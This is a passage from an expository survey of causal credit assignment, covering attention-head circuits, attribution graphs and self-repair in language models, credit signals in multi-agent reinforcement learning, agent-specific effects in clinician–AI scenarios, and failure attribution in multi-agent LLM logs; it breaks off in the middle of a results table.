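Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads, all in the last layers, had much direct effect when the final sum was the receiver. Three of them raised the score of the right name. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on that name and copied whichever name they attended to, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Two other heads lowered the right name's score.

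The next step was to find out what made the name movers attend to "Mary". The receiver was now the name movers' query, the part of a head's calculation that determines which positions it attends to. Other components were frozen only up to the name movers, so later computation could change in response to their new attention. Four heads in earlier layers steered the name movers away from "John", the name that occurs twice.

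These four heads have little direct effect on the answer but a large total effect. Wang and colleagues used activation patching to replace the heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, and let the rest of the network respond. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name about as strongly as it had favored the right one.

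### Attribution graphs

Path patching examines one set of paths at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, present a way to map the influences on a single answer all at once. They call the resulting map an attribution graph.

They begin by training a substitute for the network's MLPs. The substitute reproduces the MLPs' outputs from a large stock of features, units of which only about a hundred are active at any position and many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as the word "digital". For the prompt under study they add back whatever the substitute gets wrong, so that the totals match the real network exactly. Then they freeze every attention pattern and every normalisation factor at its value in the actual run. With those frozen, each feature's influence on a later one is linear, apart from what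 passes through features in between:

strength of the link from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The links into a feature add up to its input. If one link contributes 3 and another contributes 2, the input is 5, and without the first source it would have been 2. Each link is a direct effect, and chains of links are indirect effects. A full graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the behaviour explained by 20%.

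In one example, a prompt introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket followed by the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths to the answer, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letters of those words.

Freezing the attention patterns gives shares of credit that add up without a remainder, which is an advantage over ablation. But attention patterns themselves depend on earlier features. If the word "Digital" had been absent, later heads might have attended elsewhere, and the graph leaves out any such influence. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" gets almost no credit for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it influences the answer mainly by affecting where heads attend, in which case its near-zero credit comes from the method.

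They test their graphs by suppressing features in the original network and checking whether downstream features change as predicted. The results mostly agree with the graphs. However, these tests also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show that a graph is right about what happens given where the heads attended, but they can't reveal the credit a feature would get for changing where the heads attend.

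### Giving credit for attention

For some prompts, the omitted part is nearly the whole explanation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original kind of graph shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which is accurate but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of some other word. Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem. The graph shows that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list of options, but not why the model chose it over "A" or "C".

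Their remedy uses the way a head computes its attention. Before the weights comes a score for each pair of positions, found by multiplying the running sum at the attending position, a fixed matrix, and the running sum at the position that might receive attention. If each running sum is itself a sum of features, we can multiply out the brackets:

attention score = sum over all pairs of (activity of i × activity of j × compatibility of i and j) + remainder

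Here i is a feature at the attending position, j is a feature at the other position, and the remainder covers constants and whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms show which pairs of features produced the score. In the Aunt Sally example, one important feature on the "Sally" token represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues scaled this feature down only where certain heads compute their attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. In another test, Haiku had to give the opposite of the French word "petit" (small). When they suppressed features for "opposite" at the attending position, Haiku predicted synonyms of "petit" instead.

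We also need to know which attention heads carried each link. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer of heads, but the influence through the MLPs is then no longer linear.

These scores have two limits as explanations. Each term is a product, so it is zero if either feature is missing, and the calculation credits the pair without dividing the credit between them. A head also weights each position by its score relative to the others, so it may attend to "Sally" mainly because every other word scored low. Kamath and colleagues can see the scores at the other positions but cannot automatically identify which ones mattered.

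Two papers from 2026 approach the same problem with simpler methods. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable parts, and attribute a high attention score to the features that line up within them. They first checked the method in a simplified setting, then found such parts in large language models, some for categories of meaning and others for features that bind items together. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens. Their method needs only one run of the model, without patching or a trained substitute. It is still based on a counterfactual idea, because it looks for the smallest set of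 earlier components, and the smallest part of their output, without which the head would not have attended as it did.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The heads that steer the name movers have a large total effect but a small direct one, whereas the name movers themselves have a large direct effect but a small total one. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

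When they repeated the path patching on the damaged network, they found that other heads were now supplying the right name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name mover heads. Four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers. The other four varied, and one of them mostly copied the wrong name. The two heads that normally work against the right answer opposed it less, and one of them began to support it.

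This closely resembles preemption, with the name movers in the place of Suzy's rock. The finding covers only one small model and one kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues guessed that the effect came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they measured every layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer, replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured every layer again. In their examples, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. They called this the Hydra effect. Compensation evidently doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still explain the backups in GPT-2 small.

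McGrath and colleagues also found a change in the late MLPs. In the intact network, these often subtract from the score of the leading answer, which they call erasure. The MLPs subtract less when the heads that promote that answer are removed. Replacement by other heads accounted for most of the compensation when they removed an early layer, but at layer 23 of 32, where the compensation tracked the loss most closely, nearly all of it came from MLPs that had stopped erasing.

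A small model shows why this matters for credit. Let a component x copy an input u, and let a later component add f to it, so that the output is

y = x + f

Under pure erasure, f = −x, so the output is 0 whether or not we remove x. Under pure self-repair, f is 0 while x is working and u if x fails, so the output is u whether or not we remove x. In both cases, removing x has a total effect of zero and a direct effect of −u, so we can't tell from these two effects alone whether x produced the answer or added something that a later component removed.

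Erasure has the same structure as the case in which a bodyguard's antidote prompts an assassin to add poison. We find a direct effect of x only if we imagine that the later component still subtracts u when u is absent, which corresponds to coffee with the poison but no antidote. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at which later components changed and what they were doing before, as McGrath and colleagues did.

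### How much of it is repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether compensation also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the two effects:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In our earlier example with A and B, it is 1.2.

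Rushing and Nanda did this for Pythia-1B, an openly available model, on a million tokens of text like its training data. They ran similar tests on several other model families and sizes. In all of them, the loss of many heads in the later layers was partly repaired. The repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied widely from token to token, from almost none to so much that the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, they found no clear relation between the size of the direct effect and the damage from removing the head.

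They also found self-repair in heads of the last layer, with no heads or MLPs after them to take over. The cause was the normalisation factor. Taking away a head that agrees with the rest of the running sum makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the factor before the change and S′ the factor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

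Suppose that the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so more than half of the loss disappears although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as rough because such percentages are hard to measure well. This part of self-repair is a by-product of arithmetic, so it would be a mistake to describe it as a backup mechanism.

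Much of the repair within MLPs came from a few neurons that normally erase part of a head's effect. On the tokens where one late head in Llama-7B mattered most, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

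It is puzzling that a network has backups, since nobody removes its heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor robustness. Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the running sum is a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. Many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one does it unless it has already been done. If we remove that head, a later one does the job instead. In support, they report that if the backup name movers receive the running sum that the name movers normally read, the backups begin to move names too. However, some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired, and the hypothesis doesn't obviously fit circuits in which several heads have to work in sequence.

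### Evidence from newer models

GPT-2 small, Pythia and the first Llama models are outdated, so their exact percentages are only of historical interest, but the same compensation also appears in more recent systems. Kamath and colleagues had to weaken the aunt-or-uncle feature in roughly 3 to 10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to change its answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suggest that later heads begin to attend when earlier ones stop, but they mention this only in passing and leave a proper study for future work.

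Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something like erasure in runs without any intervention. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, they compared what each layer adds to the running sum with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites, was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If layers simply built on one another, it should be positive or near zero. Layers further apart showed no such tendency. The pattern was absent from untrained models and appeared gradually during training.

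An earlier layer that affects both neighbours could produce a correlation like this, so Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly as it grew, almost linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often switched to adding in the missing direction, especially in the early layers. This looks like self-repair, though they warn that such an extreme change may trigger some other mechanism.

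A layer opposes only some of what the previous layer contributes. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in each direction of its input. They looked at the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest, which account for a little over 15% of that contribution's variance. In a large group of these, the layer subtracted about as much as the previous layer had added, and in a smaller group it increased the contribution by about half. They suggest, but did not test, that a layer adds several candidate interpretations of a token and the next layer, which can use more context, removes the wrong ones.

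If the next layer removes part of a contribution one for one, a measure that holds the next layer fixed still gives credit for that part, even though it never reached the output. Earlier studies had mostly inferred this erasure from what happened after an ablation, but Patrawala and colleagues found it in nearly every token of ordinary text. They measured the directions of vectors, not effects on answers, so we can't tell from their results how far a particular direct effect is overstated. This erasure also can't be the source of the backup name movers, because GPT-2 was one of the families in which neighbouring layers showed no such opposition.

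### Is a head important if another would replace it?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important if the network compensates perfectly for its removal.

A name mover can be considered important for the same reason as Suzy: on that run, the answer came largely from the name movers' outputs, and the backups contributed little. McGrath and colleagues add that ablation may be misleading for the components that matter most, since these are more likely to be robust to it. They suggest that Halpern's theory of actual causation might help to settle which components are responsible. On that theory, a name mover is a cause if removing it while the backups were frozen would have changed the answer.

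On the other hand, a claim that a component is important is often a prediction about what removing it will do. Someone who relies on the direct effect to stop the model from completing such sentences would delete the name movers and find that almost nothing had changed, which they could have predicted from the total effect.

It is easier to choose between the measures once we write down the question.

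| Question | Measure | What stays at its actual value |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model do without this head? | Activation patching or ablation | Nothing downstream |
| How much of the answer did this head supply itself? | Direct contribution, or path patching to the final sum | Later heads, and in some versions MLPs and normalisation |
| Which heads made this head attend where it did? | Path patching to its query | Other heads, up to the receiver |
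| Which features produced the answer, given where the heads attended? | Attribution graph | Attention patterns and normalisation factors |
| Which features produced an attention score? | Attribution of the score to pairs of features | The rest of the running sum at both positions |

The defence of direct effects works only when later components don't cancel the head's contribution. There is good reason to think they don't cancel the name movers' contribution, because these heads copy the right name and the model outputs it. But if the next layer largely cancels a layer's output, a large direct effect is poor evidence that the layer did anything useful. A gap between the two measures is therefore a reason to examine the later components before assigning credit. Rushing and Nanda advise either replacing outputs with something other than zero, because zero distorts the normalisation factor most,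 or freezing that factor during the test.

The dispute matters less for many purposes, such as finding the heads involved in a task, where a researcher only needs to decide which heads to include. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than all the others, so an important head will still stand out even if the network partly repairs the damage from removing it. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified, particularly if the network repairs the damage more for some than for others.

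Whether to include the backup heads depends on what the explanation is for. Wang and colleagues compared two descriptions of how GPT-2 small finds the right name, one with all 26 heads they had identified and a simpler one without the backups or the heads that oppose the answer. With every head outside the description knocked out, the simpler version came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the full version was off by 0.46. The simpler version described the undamaged model well, but it failed when they knocked out further heads from both the description and the model, because it omitted the model's backups. The full version did much better on that test, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between it and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that it also missed some of the model's ways of finding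 the name.

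## How is credit assigned among agents that learn or act together?

When agents share a task, each agent's actions change the situation in which the others choose their next moves. During training, each agent needs a signal that reflects its own contribution. After an episode (a single run of the task from start to end), a reviewer may want to know how a particular decision led to the result. Researchers have mostly let the other agents respond when designing training signals, and have turned to non-foretracking counterfactuals to explain finished episodes.

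### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A team of agents often receives a single reward for its members' combined actions. If each agent learns from this shared reward, the other agents' choices add noise to its learning signal.

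David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, proposed giving each agent a difference reward instead. If G is the team's reward, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with i's replaced by a default)

The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so an action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of the noise.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the difference reward on a problem about a crowded bar. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to go out. A night with x guests is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the team, which is highest at six guests. A seventh guest lowers the night's value from 2.207 to 2.180. If that value is split equally, each of the seven guests still receives 0.31, so they have an incentive to come back. The difference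 reward, with "stay at home" as the default, gives each of them −0.027.

Agents that learned from equal shares did worse over time. Agents that learned from the team's reward reached the best result, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In a typical run, the agents with the difference reward settled on six guests on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, a solution that no agent would have chosen out of self-interest.

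Wolpert and colleagues called their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film. In its general form, it replaces the agent's action and everything the action affects with a fixed null value. They describe this operation as "fictional" because the system may be unable to produce the resulting history. They consider this a strength because nobody has to work out how the other agents would have responded.

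In the bar problem, they simplified further by removing only the agent's own picks. They kept the other agents' picks the same, even in later weeks, although the agent's attendance had slightly changed the rewards from which the others learned. Over a whole run, this is a non-foretracking counterfactual. It did no harm here because the effects it ignores are small.

### The COMA baseline

The default action is an awkward part of the difference reward. Suppose two agents, A and B, search separate halves of an archive at the same time, and each can search thoroughly or skim. The team's reward is as follows.

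| | B thorough | B skims |
|---|---|---|
| A thorough | 10 | 2 |
| A skims | 6 | 0 |

In one run, A searches thoroughly and B skims, so the team gets 2. If the default action is skimming, A's difference reward is 2 − 0 = 2 and B's is 2 − 2 = 0. If the default is searching thoroughly, A's is 2 − 2 = 0 and B's is 2 − 10 = −8.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the default with an average over what the agent might have done. Their method, COMA, belongs to a family in which an agent makes the action it took more likely when its signal is positive and less likely when it is negative. Such methods usually subtract a baseline, a number that represents what to expect. The baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action, because it then makes the signal less noisy without changing what the agent learns on average.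 COMA's signal for agent i is

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) · Q(s, u with i's action replaced by u′ᵢ)

Here s is the situation, u lists all the agents' current actions, and πᵢ(u′ᵢ) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to action u′ᵢ. The sum runs over all the actions open to i. Q is the expected total reward from now on, with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

Suppose that both agents search thoroughly half the time and that the task ends after this step. Then

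A's signal = 2 − (½ · 2 + ½ · 0) = 1

B's signal = 2 − (½ · 10 + ½ · 2) = −4

So COMA encourages A to be thorough and discourages B from skimming. Without COMA, both agents would learn from the team's reward of 2 minus its average of 4.5, and this signal of −2.5 would discourage A's thorough search as well as B's skimming. COMA's signals, 1 for A and −4 for B, are not shares of the team's reward, and their sum has no meaning. This isn't a problem because each agent uses only its own signal.

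Tumer and Wolpert had already studied a reward of this form, which they called the aristocrat utility, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. They gave each agent one faulty measuring device and had the agents decide which devices to include so that the errors would cancel. Agents with this reward did best, and with 1,000 agents the result was up to twenty times better than with a simple search. But a reward that contains an average over the agent's policy is circular, because it depends on the policy it is used to train. Foerster and colleagues explain that COMA avoids this problem by using the average only as a baseline, whose expected effect on learning is zero.

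A neural network called the critic estimates Q. It takes the full situation and the other agents' actions as inputs and returns one value for each action open to agent i. With five agents and ten actions each, it therefore needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000. The critic is used only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. In small battles in the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than comparable methods, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that had access to information about the whole battlefield.

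### Which actions COMA holds fixed

Foerster and colleagues' baseline keeps the other agents' actions fixed, but this does not make the counterfactual non-foretracking, meaning one that ignores the effects of the changed action. All the agents act simultaneously at each step, so one agent's current action is not an effect of another's, and holding it fixed does not ignore any effect of the change.

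COMA lets the other agents' later actions change in response to A's action. Q is the average return over everything that could happen after the current step if all the agents follow their policies. If A's skimming would lead B to search more carefully at the next step, Q includes the effect of that response. COMA therefore estimates a total effect, and it treats an action as unimportant if a teammate would have made up for it.

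This depends on timing. If B saw A's choice before acting within the same step, B's action would be an effect of A's, and the same formula would hold B's action fixed only by stipulation. Someone applying COMA to a pipeline where one model reads another's output has to decide what counts as a step before knowing which effect the method measures.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) generalises the rule about what a baseline may contain. In its example, Alice plays football with strangers and makes mistakes, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and before the game Alice expects about 0. If that expectation is the baseline, the win reinforces all her mistakes. If the baseline also includes Megan's skill, it is close to 1, and Alice correctly learns almost nothing from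 the win. Megan's skill can go into the baseline, even though Alice learned of it only afterwards, because Alice's play did not cause it.

The baseline could not include the final score, because Alice's play affected it, and a baseline that contains effects of the action generally biases learning. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the extra information is independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted, the signal is unbiased and no noisier than before. So the test for whether a baseline can safely include something is almost the same as the test for whether a counterfactual can harmlessly hold it fixed. They also point out that a value function like Q averages over possible futures, so it gives the expected result of acting differently in such a situation, not what would have happened in this particular run.

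Later work has kept COMA's idea but changed how the baseline is calculated. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method for teams whose size changes during an episode. It trains a separate network to predict the baseline from the other agents' observations and actions and the agent's own observation, but not its action, instead of averaging a critic's values over the agent's possible actions. Other researchers have put more information into the baseline. Mesnard and colleagues mention a StarCraft II system whose baseline used the opponent's private observations. Introductory texts now cover COMA. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as a descendant of difference rewards, and *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes its baseline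 as subtracting what the other agents appear to have contributed.

### Keeping effects and reweighting them

A learning method can also keep the actual effects of an action without introducing bias if it accounts for how likely those effects would have been under a different action. *Hindsight Network Credit Assignment* (Young, 2022) does this for neural networks whose units choose their outputs at random from a short list, usually 0 or 1. Each unit acts like a small agent with its own policy. Its children are the units that receive its output, and the whole network gets one reward, R.

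The standard method, called REINFORCE, makes whatever each unit did more likely in proportion to R, whether or not the unit's output mattered. Young's method keeps the outputs that the children actually produced and asks how probable they would have been under each output that the unit could have given:

weight of output φ = P(children's actual outputs if the unit gives φ) / average of this probability over the unit's policy

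The unit then adjusts the probability of every possible output, not only the one it gave:

update = sum over φ of (weight of φ × gradient of φ's probability × R)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the unit's parameters to make φ more likely.

Suppose that a unit outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability, and that its only child produced a 1. The child does this 90% of the time when the unit outputs 1 and 30% of the time when it outputs 0, so the average is 60%. Output 1 gets a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and output 0 a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. After a positive reward, the unit becomes more likely to output 1. If the child's output did not depend on the unit's, both weights would be 1. Making one output more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount, so the changes would cancel and the unit would learn nothing from a reward it did not influence.

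Young's method gives less weight to alternatives that are less compatible with what the child did, so this is not quite a non-foretracking counterfactual. In our question-answering system, a wrong draft always triggers the checker, so a wrong draft with an idle checker would have a weight of zero.

The reward stays valid because a unit can affect the outcome only through its children. Once we know what the children and their other inputs did, knowing the unit's own output doesn't help us predict R. Young proves from this that the method is correct on average and never noisier than REINFORCE. Averaged over many runs, it therefore estimates a total effect. If the writer in our system chose between right and wrong drafts at random, the user would get a correct answer either way. A run with a right draft would therefore push the writer towards right drafts, a run with a wrong draft would push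 it equally towards wrong ones, and the pushes would cancel.

Young tested networks with one to three layers of 200 units on recognising handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The new method learned much better than REINFORCE at every depth, though both did worse as layers were added. The proof assumes each unit has its own parameters, but COMA's agents share weights, which raises separate problems.

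### Explaining a finished episode

Someone reviewing a single failure can't rely on averages over many runs. In the sepsis simulation, an AI assistant proposes a treatment at each round and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose the assistant proposed treatment C, the patient did badly, and proposing treatment E instead would probably have led to a better outcome. It's unclear what this tells us about the assistant, because E may be better for the patient, or proposing it might only have led the clinician to override the assistant.

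To separate these possibilities, we could measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician while keeping the assistant's later proposals as they actually were. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, object that the clinician would then be responding to an assistant whose proposals don't depend on what the clinician does. Their example is a clinician who ignores the assistant's proposals and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. In their two-step version of the case, this measure is always zero for such a clinician, even though a different first treatment could change the patient's condition and the clinician would respond to that change.

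Their alternative compares three versions of the episode:

1. Change the action, let everyone respond, and record what each agent does afterwards.
2. Leave the episode as it actually happened.
3. Leave the original action as it was, but make the clinician take the later actions recorded in version 1, while the assistant repeats its actual ones.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in version 3 minus the outcome in version 2. The clinician's later actions are the ones they would take with a responsive assistant, but only the clinician's actions differ from the real ones when we measure the outcome.

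### Splitting the total effect

In the later paper from which the sepsis case comes, Triantafyllou and colleagues use this idea to split a decision's total effect between the agents and the environment. Let a be the actual action and a′ the alternative. Let b be the later actions of all the agents as they were, and b′ those they would have taken after a′. Write Y(a, b) for the expected outcome with action a and later actions b. Then

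total effect = Y(a′, b′) − Y(a, b)

agent-specific effect = Y(a, b′) − Y(a, b)

state-specific effect = Y(a′, b) − Y(a, b)

The state-specific effect, which is non-foretracking, measures how changing the action would affect the outcome through the patient's condition if nobody's later decisions changed. The agent-specific effect measures how the outcome would change if the action stayed the same but the later agents made the decisions they would have made had it changed.

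Suppose that a treatment failed, so that Y(a, b) = 0, and that the chances of success for the other combinations are these:

| | Later actions as they were | Later actions as they would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Actual treatment | 0 | 0.3 |
| Alternative treatment | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The total effect is 0.9, but the agent-specific effect of 0.3 and the state-specific effect of 0.2 add up to only 0.5. The remaining 0.4 is an interaction between the treatment and the follow-up. The alternative treatment works much better with the follow-up it would have prompted, and each of the smaller effects is measured by changing only one of them.

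To get an exact split, we can start from Y(a, b), change the later actions first, and then change the treatment:

total effect = [Y(a, b′) − Y(a, b)] + [Y(a′, b′) − Y(a, b′)]

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the agent-specific effect. The rest is the state-specific effect of going back from a′ to a, with the sign reversed, when the later actions are already b′. Triantafyllou and colleagues call it the reverse state-specific effect, so

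total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In the example, the reverse effect is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9. This is Pearl's identity for direct and indirect effects, applied to agents and states. It assigns the whole interaction to the environment. Changing the treatment first and the later actions second would give an equally exact split of 0.2 for the environment and 0.7 for the agents. The percentages therefore depend partly on a convention about the order.

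Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 0.374, or 45.6%, of the total effect of about 0.82 in the sepsis case to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted after the override. The remaining 0.446 comes from the override's influence on the patient's state. They use the Shapley value, a rule for sharing a joint effect, to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the assistant, and the assistant gets the larger share.

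They suggest that we could use such a split to assign blame. We can expect a clinician to foresee what a treatment does to a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar assistant will react to it. If we leave out the part that runs through the assistant, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. Moving from causal credit to blame requires a moral premise about what the clinician should have foreseen.

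The agents themselves also interact. In 600 failed treatments, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The clinician-specific and assistant-specific effects did not add up to the effect through both, with a discrepancy of up to 95%.

### An experiment with a language-model planner

In their other experiment, two actors, A₁ and A₂, fetch coloured objects on a grid and deliver them. A language model, Llama 2, plans the work and tells each actor what to pick up and where to take it. Pink objects are worth 180 and green ones 150. On the way, the actors cross coloured cells that impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour.

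In the actual run, both actors picked up pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues then simulated an alternative in which A₂ disobeyed and took a green object. The planner responded by sending A₂ to the green delivery point, and the total reward was 199.0. The reward was higher because A₂ incurred smaller penalties on the way, which more than made up for the lower value of the object it delivered.

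The agent-specific and state-specific effects can't simply be added to get the total effect. A₂ actually received a penalty of 25 in each of four pink cells. For the agent-specific effect, it takes the green route but is penalized as if it were carrying the pink object, at 30 to 50 per cell. For the state-specific effect, it takes the pink route but is penalized as if it were carrying the green object, at 30 to 70 per cell. Both effects are negative, but the total effect is positive because the penalty for carrying the green object through green cells is only 5 to 15.

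The method assigned the entire agent-specific effect to A₂ and none to A₁ or the planner. Giving A₁ no credit is reasonable, because it never responded to the change. The planner did respond, and its new instruction sent A₂ to the right place. It gets no credit because it cannot move anything on the grid, so its instruction makes no further difference once A₂'s later movements are set to what they would have been.

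Under this rule, an agent that only gives instructions gets no share of the effect that passes through later actions, however much the others depend on it. That may suit an engineer who wants to know which agent's movements changed the result, but it's a poor measure of who directed the team. People seem to judge differently. In experiments by Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, participants assigned extra responsibility to those who could influence others.

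The results for the planner were quite different in a second test, in which Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's own decision so that it told A₂ to take the green object. The total effect was the same as when A₂ disobeyed, but all of it ran through the agents, specifically A₂'s response. The state-specific effect was zero in both directions, because an instruction changes nothing on the grid until an agent follows it.

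### Noise monotonicity

In these simulated alternatives, A₁ follows its original route and receives the same penalties in the coloured cells, because the calculation keeps A₁'s luck from the actual run. A₂ enters cells it never actually visited, so the calculation draws its penalties there at random and averages over many draws to get the estimate. To reason about a single episode, we have to infer the agents' luck and then apply it to different actions.

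Observed frequencies are not enough to determine what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Suppose half of all patients recover under treatment C and half under treatment E. The same patients might recover under both, or E might save exactly those who would die under C. Both possibilities fit the data, but only in the second would E have saved a patient who died under C.

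Triantafyllou and colleagues settle such cases with an assumption called noise monotonicity. They represent the luck behind each variable as a number u, put the variable's possible values in order, and assume that more luck never leads to a lower value, whatever the causes are:

if u₁ < u₂, then f(causes, u₁) ≤ f(causes, u₂)

If recovery ranks above death, this rules out the second possibility, because a patient can't be in the luckier half under one treatment and the unluckier half under the other. It also gives exact answers when the recovery rates differ. If 50% of patients recover under C and 80% under E, a patient who died under C is in the unluckiest 50%. The unluckiest 20% would also have died under E, so this patient would have had a 30/50, or 60%, chance of recovering under E.

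If noise monotonicity holds and the random noise behind each variable is independent of the rest, the frequencies determine every counterfactual probability. Noise monotonicity is compatible with any set of frequencies, so every system of this kind has a model that satisfies it. For the same reason, no amount of ordinary data can show that noise monotonicity is false.

The assumption holds on the grid because penalties are numbers and the researchers built the simulation so that luck works this way. In the sepsis simulation, they had the frequencies but not the underlying causal model, and things like the eight possible treatments have no obvious order. They repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and drew similar conclusions about the average shares. This makes it less likely that the general pattern depends on their choice of order. But it doesn't test whether luck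 in the simulation follows any such order, and the figures of 0.374 and 0.446 for one patient depend on whether it does.

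## Which language-model agent is to blame when a joint task fails?

When a team of language models fails at a task, it leaves a log of messages that can run to more than a hundred steps. One agent may plan the work, a second search the web, a third write code and a fourth check the result, each reading what the others have written so far. The agent that gives the wrong answer may only be repeating another agent's mistake. "Blame" here means causal credit for the failure.

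### The decisive error

Most research on this question uses a benchmark called Who&When, which appeared in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, each with a label for the agent and the step that made the *decisive error*. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition out. Correct the action at step i and let the rest of the run unfold from there. The step is decisive if the corrected run succeeds, and if several steps qualify, the label goes to the first:

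decisive step = the earliest i for which correcting step i turns failure into success

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark in which the task is to count the films that two rankings have in common. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table. At step 16, an assistant compares the rankings but overlooks *Demon Slayer*, so step 19 gives the answer as five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, because the table was right and the last step only passed on the count.

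Of the 184 logs, 126 come from teams that a program assembled automatically. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator instructs a web surfer and other agents. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several annotators read each log independently and then resolved disagreements by discussion. The annotators did not rerun the systems, and the published logs record too little of each system's state for anyone else to do so. Each label is therefore an expert's untested prediction about a counterfactual.

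In the benchmark's first tests, a language model looked for the error in the log by reading all of it at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. Liao and colleagues report how often these methods match the labels, and add their own method, EMFA.

| Accuracy (%) | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built | Agent, automatic | Step, automatic |
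|---|---|---|---|---|
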